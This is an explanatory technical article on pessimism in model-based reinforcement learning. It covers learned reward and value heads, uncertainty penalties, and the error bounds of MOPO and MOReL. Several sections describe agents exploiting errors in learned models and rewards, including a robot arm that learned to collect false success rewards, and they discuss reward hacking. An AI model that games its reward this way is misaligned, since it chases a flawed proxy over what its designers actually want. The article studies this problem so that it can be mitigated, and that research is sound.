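# Pessimism about learned rewards and values in model-based agents

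## What do these agents learn, and where is their objective written down?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called the *agent*, to make a sequence of decisions. Whatever the agent acts on is called the *environment*. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. In HalfCheetah, a standard test with a simulated two-legged runner, the state lists joint angles and velocities, the action sets the torque at each joint, and the reward grows with forward speed. A *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Most of the theory assumes that the problem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

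The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The *return* from step $t$ adds up the rewards from that step on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the *discount*. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no end, and it makes early rewards count for more. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. A rough measure of how far ahead the return looks is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$.

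The rewards specify the task. The physics of HalfCheetah, for example, does not favour running over jumping. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary agent to run and kept the log of its training. They then replaced the reward recorded at each step with a reward for jumping, leaving the states and actions unchanged. They gave the relabelled log to their own agent, MOPO (Model-based Offline Policy Optimization), which learns from such logs alone. MOPO's policy scored about 4,017 on the new reward, while the best episode in the log scored 1,809.

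### The four learned parts

An agent can learn a policy directly from experience, but this often takes many interactions with the environment, which may be slow, expensive or dangerous. Model-based reinforcement learning is meant to require fewer. The agent learns to predict the environment, then uses its predictions to choose actions or to train a policy that chooses them.

The *transition model* predicts the next state from the current state and action. It learns from recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. Feeding the model's output back in as its next input produces an *imagined rollout*, a sequence of states, actions and rewards that never took place in the environment. The predicted states need not be recognisable to an observer. MuZero, the game-playing agent that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering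 Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, uses internal states that only have to support accurate predictions of the reward, the value and the policy, and need not match the board or the screen.

The *reward head* predicts the immediate reward, written $\hat r(s,a)$ for state $s$ and action $a$. Together with the transition model, it makes up the *world model*. It learns to match recorded rewards through ordinary supervised learning. MuZero uses only observed rewards as its reward targets. DreamerV3, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), does the same, training its reward predictor on stored experience. In a fixed environment, the expected reward for a given state and action doesn't depend on the policy that led the agent there, so the reward head's target stays the same when the policy changes.

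The *value head*, also called the critic, has no such fixed target. It predicts the discounted sum of future rewards *under a given policy*, so a change of policy changes the correct answer even if the environment and the rewards stay as they were. It also predicts something that takes a long time to observe. The usual remedy is *bootstrapping*, in which the value estimate for one state borrows from the estimate for the next. In the simplest version the update after one step is

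$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose $V(s) = 10$, the reward is 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $V(s') = 12$. The target is then $1 + 0.9 \times 12 = 11.8$, and $V(s)$ moves up towards it. If the correct value of $s'$ was 10, the target is too high by 1.8, and the update copies most of one state's error into another.

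Agents differ in how much of the return they take from such estimates. DreamerV3 imagines rollouts of 16 steps, but its discount of 0.997 gives it an effective horizon of roughly 330 steps. If rewards arrived at a steady rate, the first 16 steps would carry less than 5 per cent of the discounted return, and the critic would have to supply the rest. The rewards inside the rollout are also predictions, so an error in DreamerV3's reward head enters the targets for its value head. MuZero instead builds its value targets by adding several rewards received from the environment to a value estimate from its search.

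The *actor* is the policy network, which maps a state to an action. Training raises the probability of actions that lead to high predicted returns. DreamerV3's actor learns only from imagined rollouts, where the outputs of the reward head and the value head determine which behaviours it learns. The environment affects the actor only through the data used to train those two heads and the transition model.

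### Four agents compared

Two of the agents, MOPO and MOReL (Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning; Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), do *offline reinforcement learning*, which means they learn a policy from a fixed dataset with no further interaction with the environment. The states and actions that the dataset covers are its *data support*. If an offline agent misjudges an action outside the support, it will never collect the experience that would correct the mistake. DreamerV3 and MuZero, in their standard form, keep acting in the environment while they learn, so later data may reveal their mistakes.

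| Agent | Data | What it learns | Reward | What chooses the action at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Fixed dataset | Transition model and reward head in one network, in several copies; actor | Given in the theory, learned in the implementation | Actor |
| MOReL | Fixed dataset | Transition model, in several copies; actor | Given | Actor |
| DreamerV3 | Its own ongoing experience | Transition model, reward head, value head, actor | Learned | Actor |
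| MuZero | Its own ongoing experience | Transition model on internal states, reward head, value head, policy output | Learned | Tree search that uses all the learned parts |

The table lists no value head for MOPO and MOReL because neither specifies which algorithm optimises the policy, and they have a value head only if that algorithm uses one. The Dreamer line has since moved offline too, with Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from a fixed dataset (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). Its training first fits a transition model to video, then fits a reward head and a policy to the recorded rewards and actions, and finally adds a value head and improves the policy on imagined rollouts.

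MOPO and MOReL are the agents in the table with formal guarantees, and both sets of guarantees assume a known reward function. Kidambi and colleagues, who introduced MOReL, remark that the reward could be learned from data if it were unknown. Yu and colleagues do learn it in their implementation of MOPO, by training a network that outputs the next state and the reward together. A footnote extends their results to this case by treating the reward as one more component of the next state, so any bound on the state error must also bound the reward error. This extension is coherent, but it relies on an error bound that the implementation does not have. The best-known results on pessimism in model-based agents are therefore primarily about errors in the transition model.

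After training, MOPO, MOReL and DreamerV3 choose actions using the actor alone, so deleting the reward head would not change their behaviour. MuZero still uses its predicted rewards and values to choose every move, through a search that runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a penalty

These predictions are all learned from limited data, and they are more accurate in some situations than in others. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained dozens of MuZero agents on two small control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, and compared the discounted rewards that the learned model predicted with those the environment would have given. The model was less accurate for policies that differed more from the one that had collected the data. This is a problem for an agent that is meant to find a better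 policy than the one it has.

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from having too little data, and more data would reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the environment itself. After a million tosses of a fair coin, we would know its odds very precisely, but the next toss would be as unpredictable as before.

The common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an *ensemble*, several networks that start from different random weights and are trained on the data in different orders. In well-covered regions, the networks learn to make similar predictions. Elsewhere they extrapolate differently, so the spread of their predictions, the *ensemble disagreement*, is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. It is an imperfect sign because networks with the same design and data may also make the same errors. MOReL trains four networks and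 takes the largest distance between the predictions of any two. In MOPO, each network outputs a standard deviation along with its prediction, and the method takes the largest of these standard deviations. Yu and colleagues wanted an estimator that captures both kinds of uncertainty, and they concede that theirs has no theoretical guarantee.

With an estimate $u(s,a)$ of the prediction error in hand, the agent can replace the predicted reward by a more cautious one:

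$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

The subtracted amount is the *uncertainty penalty*, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. MOPO trains its actor on $\tilde r$ instead of $\hat r$. MOReL leaves the reward unchanged unless disagreement exceeds a threshold, in which case the imagined rollout moves to an absorbing state with a large negative reward.

The penalty can change which action an agent takes. Suppose an agent can take action A or action B, and four networks predict the reward of each. For A they predict 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1; for B, which the dataset hardly covers, they predict 2, 5, 9 and 12. The averages are 5 and 7, so an agent that maximises the average predicted reward takes B. Now let $u$ be the gap between the highest and lowest prediction, which is 0.2 for A and 10 for B. Subtracting $\lambda u$ from each average with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives penalised rewards of 4.9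 and 2, so the agent takes A. It does so whenever $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.2. The penalty doesn't make the prediction for B more accurate. It protects the agent if B's true reward is 2, but if the true reward is 11, the agent misses out on a good deal of reward by taking A.

The choice of $u$ matters as much as the choice of $\lambda$. Suppose the dataset contains thousands of trials of B, and B gives a reward of 2 or 12 with equal probability. All four networks now predict about 7, so the gap between them is close to zero and B still ranks above A, which is the right result for an agent that maximises expected return. MOPO instead penalises the predicted standard deviation, which is 5 for B. With $\lambda = 0.5$, B's penalised reward is 4.5, and A ranks higher if its own reward hardly varies. Such an agent can avoid a gamble even when it has learned the odds accurately.

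### What an explicit reward estimate might buy

Pessimism of this kind needs an estimate of reward or value to subtract from. An end-to-end policy, a single network that turns observations into actions, has no such estimate. In Murphy's survey of methods, REINFORCE learns only a policy. The trained network may give an action a probability of 0.8, but it doesn't estimate how much reward that action brings, so there is nothing to lower when the reward is uncertain. A designer can still keep such a policy close to the behaviour in a dataset, but this restricts what the agent does without accounting for uncertainty about reward or value, because the agent makes no such estimates.

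Model-based agents look better placed. Part of their objective is written down, in the reward head for the next step and in the value head for the longer run, and a designer can inspect these numbers and lower them where there is little evidence. This is similar to the *worst-case reward method*, which chooses the policy whose return is highest under the least favourable reward function in a stated set. If the true reward lies in that set, the policy's true return can't fall below its worst-case return. An agent with a penalised reward head also acts on a reward lower than its best estimate, but whether the same guarantee holds depends on what $u$ measures, which head receives the penalty, and how closely the actor follows the heads that trained it.

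The reward head predicts the recorded reward, which may differ from what the designers wanted. Murphy uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an agent that is rewarded for the number of paper clips and turns the world into a paper clip factory, because its user left out constraints that seemed too obvious to state. Yu and colleagues raise a milder, everyday version in their discussion of risks: engineers usually control the reward function but still find it hard to write one that produces the behaviour they have in mind. If the builders of a running robot also care about wear on its joints, but the recorded reward depends only on speed, then even a perfect reward head will predict only speed. More data will bring the ensemble into closer agreement about speed and so shrink the penalty, but neither the predicted reward nor the penalty will account for joint wear.

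## How does an optimiser exploit errors in a learned reward?

Suppose the recorded reward is exactly what the designers want, so the only errors are in the agent's predictions. The agent looks for the behaviour with the highest predicted return, and a prediction can be high because the behaviour is good or because the error happens to be large and positive. The search therefore tends to favour behaviours whose return is overestimated, even though a reward head trained on plenty of data should predict too much about as often as too little.

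### Picking the highest score

Suppose an agent is choosing among 100 plans that would each earn a return of exactly 10. Its model scores every plan with an independent, normally distributed error that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model is unbiased, so the scores average about 10, but the highest of the 100 is about 12.5 on average. The agent picks that plan, expects 12.5 and receives 10. With 10,000 plans, the highest score is about 13.9 on average and the chosen plan still earns 10, so the extra search only finds a larger error.

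Because the plans here are equally good, the agent overestimates its return but doesn't reduce it. It does get a lower return when the model is more accurate about some plans than others. Suppose 90 familiar plans are worth 10 each, with errors of standard deviation 0.2, and 10 unfamiliar plans are worth 8 each, with errors of standard deviation 3. The best familiar plan scores about 10.5 and the best unfamiliar one about 12.6. Roughly nine times in ten, the agent chooses an unfamiliar plan and gets 8 instead of 10. This is *model exploitation*, in which the agent raises its predicted return through errors in the model without raising its true return. The agent doesn't have to seek out the errors, because choosing the plan with the highest score is enough to exploit them.

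The example also shows why an uncertainty penalty might help. If the agent lowers each score by twice the standard deviation of its error, it picks an unfamiliar plan only about one time in thirty. This assumes that the agent knows how large its errors tend to be, and estimating that is the hard part in practice.

Real planners search many candidates. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports that TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned world model before every action, scores 512 action sequences in each of six rounds, or 3,072 in total. Similar sequences share much of their error, so these scores contain far fewer than 3,072 independent errors. An actor trained by gradient ascent doesn't compare a list of plans, but each update moves it towards whatever raises the prediction, whether that is real reward or error.

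### Where the errors enter

The simplest case is a reward head that receives a real state unlike those in its training data. For example, the runner in a HalfCheetah dataset might never exceed a moderate speed or land on its back. The reward head will still output a number for a fast or upturned runner, but no recorded reward has constrained that number. An agent that keeps acting in the environment may later observe the true reward for such states, but an offline agent may train its actor on the wrong number indefinitely.

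A world model can also generate states that the environment never produces. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives an example from Shooter, a simple video game in which a ship fires at three targets. Each shot gives a reward of -1, a hit in the middle of a target gives 20 and any other hit gives 10. The explosion on the screen shows which kind of hit it was. The transition model predicts each pixel of the next image from a patch of 7 by 5 pixels around it. For some pixels in the target, that patch is too small to include the bullet underneath, so the model draws the explosion wrongly and produces an image that the game cannot show.

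Recorded data cannot determine the reward for that image, because the image never occurs in the game. Giving the agent the correct reward function does not help either, because such a function could assign any number to an impossible image and still be right about every state the game can reach. Talvitie suggests that 20 is the best value for planning, because the garbled explosion represents a hit in the middle. But that value depends on the flaws of this particular transition model, and another model might produce the same image for a different reason.

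This changes what it means for a reward head to be accurate. The usual analysis adds the reward error on real states to the transition error, and it charges the largest possible reward whenever the model generates a wrong state. Talvitie instead runs the model and the environment side by side with the same actions and compares the rewards at each step:

$$\text{value error} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)|\,\big]$$

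Here $s_t$ is the real state after $t-1$ steps and $z_t$ is the imagined one. Talvitie calls the right-hand side the *hallucinated reward error* and proves that it never exceeds the corresponding bound in the usual analysis. An inaccurate imagined state adds nothing to this error if the model gives it the correct reward. In Shooter, a reward head that gives the garbled image 20 adds nothing to the sum, while one that gives it 0 adds 20, before discounting.

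The bound suggests training the head by labelling each imagined state with the reward that the environment gave at the same step. Talvitie reports that this dramatically improved planning when the transition model was flawed. Reward heads trained in the usual way, and even the "perfect" reward function, could lead to catastrophic failure. However, the theory applies only to deterministic environments and to rollouts whose actions don't depend on the current state, such as random ones, so it doesn't cover an actor that chooses actions based on the current state.

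The guarantees for MOPO and MOReL assume a known reward function. Even with a known reward, imagined returns can be unreliable because the transition model can be wrong, so its error needs a separate bound.

Errors can also reach the value head even when every predicted reward is correct. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) studies Dyna, an older design that alternates between learning from real and imagined steps. In an imagined step, the agent takes a state it has visited, asks its model for the next state and reward, and bootstraps from the value of the imagined state.

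Suppose the best action in some real state is worth 10, but the model predicts that another action leads to a state that cannot occur. The agent has never visited the impossible state, so that state still has its initial value, say 50. With a predicted reward of 0 and a discount of 0.9, the target for the other action is 45. Repeated updates move that action's value towards 45, and the agent comes to prefer it. In the basic version of Dyna, planning updates start from states that the agent has visited, so the impossible state keeps its value of 50. Trying the action for real would lower its estimated value, but Dyna can make many imagined updates for every real one, and these raise the estimate again.

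Aminmansour and colleagues call such numbers hallucinated values. Their remedy is to run the model backwards. The agent starts from a state it has observed, predicts which states could have led there, and updates those predicted states towards the rewards along the path plus the value of the observed state. Errors can still end up in the values of imagined states, but the agent no longer uses those values to update other states. In BorderWorld, an environment built to expose the problem, earlier variants of Dyna failed when the model was imperfect, while the backward method did not. The same pattern appeared on three standard benchmarks, but those results are harder to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, updates that span several steps can speed up learning for other reasons.

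A neural value head's output for an impossible state is as arbitrary as a table entry that was never updated, because the network extrapolates from states that may have little in common with it. DreamerV3 trains its critic on imagined states, but the target for each rollout still includes the critic's own estimate of the final state's value. In offline learning, errors at the end of short rollouts can make value estimates explode. A penalty based on disagreement about immediate rewards would miss these value errors, because the networks may agree on the rewards and be right.

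### How far can the return be off?

It is possible to bound the damage from reward errors and transition errors separately. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, do so for deterministic environments. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ be the largest error of the reward head over all states and actions, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ be the largest distance between the predicted next state and the true one. The bound also needs three *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how sharply a function can change. $L_f$ limits how far apart the next states can be when the current states and actions differ slightly, $L_r$ does the same for the reward, and $L_\pi$ for the action that the policy picks. Let $\kappa = 1 + L_\pi$, which counts a difference in state together with the difference in action that it can cause. Write $J(\pi)$ for the true return of policy $\pi$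 and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its return in the model. As long as $\gamma\kappa L_f$ is below 1,

$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \frac{\gamma\kappa L_r}{1-\gamma\kappa L_f}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}}{1-\gamma}$$

The reward term has a coefficient of 100 because the predicted reward can be wrong by $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ at each step, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the discount weights sum to 100. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is also 100, and an error of 0.1 at every step can shift the predicted return by 10.

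Transition errors compound. When the imagined state differs from the real one, the policy chooses a slightly different action, and both differences affect the next state. If $L_f = L_\pi = 0.5$ and $L_r = 1$, at most $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$ of the gap between the two states carries over to the next step, and the model adds a new error of up to $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$. The gap therefore levels off at no more than $4\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$. Each unit of gap can change the reward by up to 1.5, so the reward error is at most $6\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ per step, or about $600\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ over the whole discounted future. Allowing for the few steps the gap takes to build up lowers the coefficient to about 577.

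The reward error is an amount of reward and the transition error is a distance between states, so their coefficients are in different units. The almost sixfold difference between the coefficients therefore doesn't mean that transition errors matter almost six times as much. They do show how sensitive the bound is to the environment. If $L_f$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the second coefficient rises from 577 to about 1,360. At 0.7, the condition fails and the bound no longer applies. The condition also fails in many control problems, where, for example, a small difference in how a robot places its foot can decide whether it falls. Timor and colleagues leave such cases open.

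Where the bound does apply, it covers every policy with the stated $L_\pi$, including one that an optimiser has picked for its high prediction. Such a policy can fall short of the best one by at most twice the bound, since the model's prediction may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best. However, both errors in the bound are worst cases over all states and actions, which a test set cannot measure. A reward head may be accurate to within 0.01 on almost every recorded state and wrong by 5 in a region without data, and an optimiser may lead the agent there.

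The same gap between average and worst case limits another experiment in the paper. Timor and colleagues measured how fast the errors of the reward head and the transition model shrink with more data in a synthetic control problem. Ten times as much data cut the reward head's squared error by a factor of about 9, but the transition model's by only about 1.3. This is some reason to expect the reward head to be easier to learn, as it predicts one number and the transition model predicts a whole state. But these are average errors on held-out data, used as stand-ins for the worst-case errors in the theory, so they don't measure how accurate the reward head is in the states a new policy will reach.

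The bound is also usually loose. Timor and colleagues tested it on 525 combinations of environment, policy and perturbed model, 150 of them synthetic and 375 from a standard family of linear control problems with quadratic rewards. It held in every test, and the median ratio of the bound to the actual gap was about 65 overall, about 29 for the control problems and about 286 for the synthetic ones. Dividing the bound by 65 would still be unsafe, because in the tightest cases of both kinds the actual gap was more than 99 per cent of the bound.

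### Noise averages out, bias does not

In the example of the 100 plans, the agent picked an overrated plan even though the errors had mean zero. Yet Timor and colleagues prove that zero-mean noise in the reward leaves training with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, correct on average. The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of error.

Their theorem is about noise drawn afresh for every reward, so a reward that was overestimated once is as likely to be underestimated the next time. The estimated gradient is then right on average, and the extra variance is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts. If the scores of the 100 plans had such noise, averaging 100 scores for each plan would reduce the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, and the best mean score would be about 10.25 instead of 12.5.

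A trained reward head doesn't behave like this. Between updates it is a fixed function, so the same state and action always produce the same error. Timor and colleagues write this error as a bias $b(s,a)$ added to the true reward. Let $g$ be the correct gradient and $B(\theta)$ the expected discounted sum of $b$ over a rollout of the policy with parameters $\theta$. The average estimated gradient is then

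$$g + \nabla_\theta B(\theta)$$

More rollouts bring the estimate closer to this sum, which is the wrong target unless the second term is zero. The second term favours behaviour that collects more bias, so the actor learns to seek out states where the head overstates the reward. The harm depends on how the bias differs between the behaviours available to the agent. A head that overstates every reward by the same amount does no harm over a fixed number of steps, because every policy collects the same total error.

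This is why imagining more rollouts does not fix a faulty reward head. Only new information about the reward, or caution where that information is missing, can change $b$ or its effect.

### When the model reverses a ranking

Errors in predicted return lead to a bad choice only when they change which policy ranks highest. Suppose policy A earns 10 in the environment and 20 in the model, while policy B earns 8 and 15. Both predictions are far too high, but the agent still picks A, the better policy. Now suppose A earns 10 in both, while B earns 9.9 in the environment and 10.1 in the model. The only error is 0.2, but it makes the agent pick B, the worse policy.

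*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds its definition on such reversals. The reward function stays fixed, and there are two transition models, $\mathcal T$ for the environment and $\mathcal T'$ for the agent's approximation. The pair is *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi)$$

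The main theorem shows that exploitability is almost unavoidable. It applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning at least one policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. On such a set, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

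The proof compares the directions in which each model's return rises fastest at a given policy. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other, so the original and changed policies form the reversed pair. If the directions agree wherever both exist, the two models must rank all the policies alike. The result also holds when only good policies are kept, meaning those within any fixed margin of the best one.

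The theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, but the reversal may be tiny, and an optimiser may never compare those two policies. The theorem also applies only if the policy set contains an open subset. The set of policies that a small network can represent may not contain one if the network cannot adjust its action probabilities independently in every state.

The paper therefore goes on to reversals of a given size. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if each prefers a different policy of some pair by more than $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the learned model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ can occur as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

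$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ this simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A model that misplaces at most 1 per cent of the probability has a safe horizon of 11 steps. For a horizon of about 100 steps, the model may misplace no more than one part in 10,000. DreamerV3's effective horizon of roughly 330 steps would require a limit of about nine parts in a million, if the theorem covered agents with continuous internal states. A rougher rule is that the horizon should stay below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, so a horizon ten times as long requires a model a hundred times as accurate. The exact formula is tight, meaning that some pairs of models reach the limit, though typical pairs may do much better.

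The results on exploitation hold the reward fixed, so they do not cover a faulty reward head. For that case, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* draws on an earlier definition of *reward hacking* by Skalse and colleagues. Two reward functions are hackable in a given environment if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. When the reward head is wrong but the transition model is right, the true reward and the predicted reward can be treated as these two functions. The definition also fits the robot from the earlier example, whose builders care about joint wear but record only speed.

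The two notions are related in one direction. For any exploitable pair of transition models, some second reward function makes the same two policies swap places in the real environment. One such function rewards the state-action pairs visited more often by the truly worse policy than by the better one. The converse fails. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for action $a_1$ and nothing else, and the other gives 1 for action $a_2$. They have no optimal policy in common, but each return depends only on the actions taken, so changing the transition model cannot alter how policies rank under either reward. An agent can have a flawless transition model, with no exploitation possible, and still maximise the wrong reward.

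### Predicted and actual reward in practice

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm on the Assemble-Nut task. The reward came from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, which received the camera images and a written instruction and output 1 for success or 0 for failure. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose while true success stayed at zero. The vision-language model often output 1 too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut, and the policy learned to obtain those false rewards.

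The states in this experiment came from a simulator, so the agent was exploiting wrong rewards on reachable states, not impossible ones. But the set-up made exploitation unusually easy, because the vision-language model was frozen and the agent never received the true reward. DreamerV3's reward head would have kept training on the zeros that the environment returned. It is also unclear whether an ensemble would have helped. Several vision-language models with similar training might all mistake a lifted nut for a finished job, and a penalty based on their disagreement would then be zero.

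Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the problem by making the reward stricter. Their method, Demo2Reward, uses a few demonstrations to rewrite the instruction before training begins. On a can-moving task, the model classified 26.1 per cent of the unsuccessful clips as successful when given the original instruction. The rewritten instruction reduced this to zero, but the model then missed 31.2 per cent of the real successes, having missed none before. These figures come from the same demonstrations that guided the rewriting, so they probably overstate how well the method works.

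The search for a better instruction deliberately gave correctly recognised successes only a hundredth of the weight of correctly recognised failures. This makes sense because an optimiser will exploit a false success repeatedly, whereas a missed success mostly slows learning. Taken to the extreme, the same preference produces an instruction that never grants any reward, and the researchers had to restart the search several times to avoid this. Similarly, an uncertainty penalty with too large a $\lambda$ makes the agent avoid everything it has not already seen.

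The stricter reward raised success rates by up to 40 per cent on the simulated tasks, and by about 20 per cent after around 100 episodes on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. The robot's policy under the original instruction was weaker but not useless, so a flawed reward does not always lead to total failure.

Spieler and Behnke found little sign of exploitation in a very different setting. Their planner, Dream-MPC, takes a few action sequences proposed by the actor and improves each by gradient ascent on its predicted return. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the real result and plans again. They added the planner to Dreamer, a predecessor of DreamerV3, with 15-step rollouts and no uncertainty penalty. On Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent must swing a two-link pendulum upright, predicted returns were close to actual returns across three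 training runs with ten test episodes each.

Spieler and Behnke suggest that the horizon was short enough to keep errors from building up, and that replanning corrected some of them. Both explanations fit the theory. The amount of search may also have mattered. This version of Dream-MPC evaluates the world model 75 times per decision, while two of the planners they compared it with do so 120,000 times. It therefore has fewer chances to find a large error, and its candidates stay close to behaviour that the actor already produces. When Spieler and Behnke lengthened the horizon or added optimisation steps in another version of the planner, performance sometimes fell, which they think may be due to an inaccurate model. However, the small gaps come from a single task, and they caution that models of other environments may be less accurate.

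Their results on Dog Run, a harder task with a simulated dog that has 38 action dimensions, are less reassuring. TD-MPC2's value head overestimated values early in training and underestimated them at the end. In BMPC, a related agent that they gave five value networks, episodes with more disagreement among the networks had much lower returns, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93 depending on the planner. Disagreement correlated less strongly, at 0.46 to 0.68, with the actual error in the value estimates, which is what a penalty is meant to offset.

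The main version of Dream-MPC subtracts a penalty based on this disagreement, and the penalty's effect depended heavily on the planner. When Spieler and Behnke added the same penalty to TD-MPC2's own planner at test time, the mean score on eight humanoid tasks fell from 761 to 166. Nearly all of the drop came from one task, reaching for a point with the left hand, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399. When Dream-MPC planned for BMPC on that task, the penalty barely changed the score, which was 4,348 with it and 4,239 without.

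## What do MOPO and MOReL guarantee, and against which errors?

An uncertainty penalty protects an agent only if it is at least as large as the return the agent could lose from a wrong prediction. MOPO and MOReL each prove a bound of this kind for errors in the transition model. Accounting for errors in a learned reward head requires an extra term. MOPO's implementation uses a different penalty from the one in its proof.

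### How one wrong transition changes the return

Write $T$ for the environment's transition probabilities and $\hat T$ for the learned ones. As before, $J(\pi)$ is the true return of policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ is its return in the model. To compare the two, Yu and colleagues consider rollouts that start in the model and switch to the environment partway through. Let $W_j$ be the expected return when the first $j$ transitions come from the model and all later ones come from the environment. Then $W_0$ is the true return, and $W_j$ approaches the model's return as $j$ grows, so

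$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} (W_{j+1} - W_j)$$

Each difference in this sum comes from a single transition. Both rollouts follow the model to some state $s_j$ and take the same action there. One then moves to a state predicted by the model, the other moves to a state produced by the environment, and from that point both continue in the environment. The rewards up to and including step $j$ cancel, because the rollouts have the same states, the same actions and the same reward function. What remains is the difference in value between the two next states:

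$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T(s,a)}[V^\pi(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}[V^\pi(s')]$$

Here $V^\pi$ is the true value function of the policy, with no learned estimate in it. Adding up the differences gives the *telescoping lemma*:

$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, G(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the model is wrong only on the first step, where it predicts a state worth 12 but the environment would lead to one worth 10. Then $G = 2$, and the model overstates the return by $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$.

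The expectation is over imagined rollouts, and an offline agent can generate any number of these. But the agent can't compute $G$ because $T$ and $V^\pi$ are unknown, so the next step is to replace $G$ with an upper bound.

### The penalty in the proof

Yu and colleagues bound $|G|$ by a constant $c$ times a distance between $\hat T(s,a)$ and $T(s,a)$. Both $c$ and the distance depend on the assumptions about the value function. If rewards never exceed $r_{\max}$ in size, no value exceeds $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so this bound can serve as $c$. The distance is then the *total variation*, which measures how much probability the model puts on the wrong next states. If instead the value function is assumed to have a Lipschitz constant $L_v$, so that nearby states have similar values, then $c = L_v$ and the distance is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability would have to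 move to turn one distribution into the other. When both the model and the environment are deterministic, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the predicted next state and the true one.

An *admissible error estimator* is a function $u(s,a)$ that is at least as large as the chosen distance at every state and action. With such a function and the weight $\lambda = \gamma c$, the lemma gives

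$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (r - \gamma G)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (r - \lambda u)\Big] = \tilde J(\pi)$$

The right-hand side is the return in the *pessimistic MDP*, which has the learned transitions and the penalised reward $\tilde r = r - \lambda u$. The inequality holds for every policy, including one that an optimiser picked for its high score. The optimiser can still pick the policy whose return the learned model overestimates most, but the penalty subtracts at least as much as the model's errors could add.

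A lower bound alone would be cheap, since an enormous penalty also provides one. Theorem 4.4 shows that the agent doesn't give up too much. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises $\tilde J$, and let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the expected discounted sum of $u$ over the imagined rollouts of $\pi$. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde J(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde J(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - \lambda\epsilon_u(\pi) \ge J(\pi) - 2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$$

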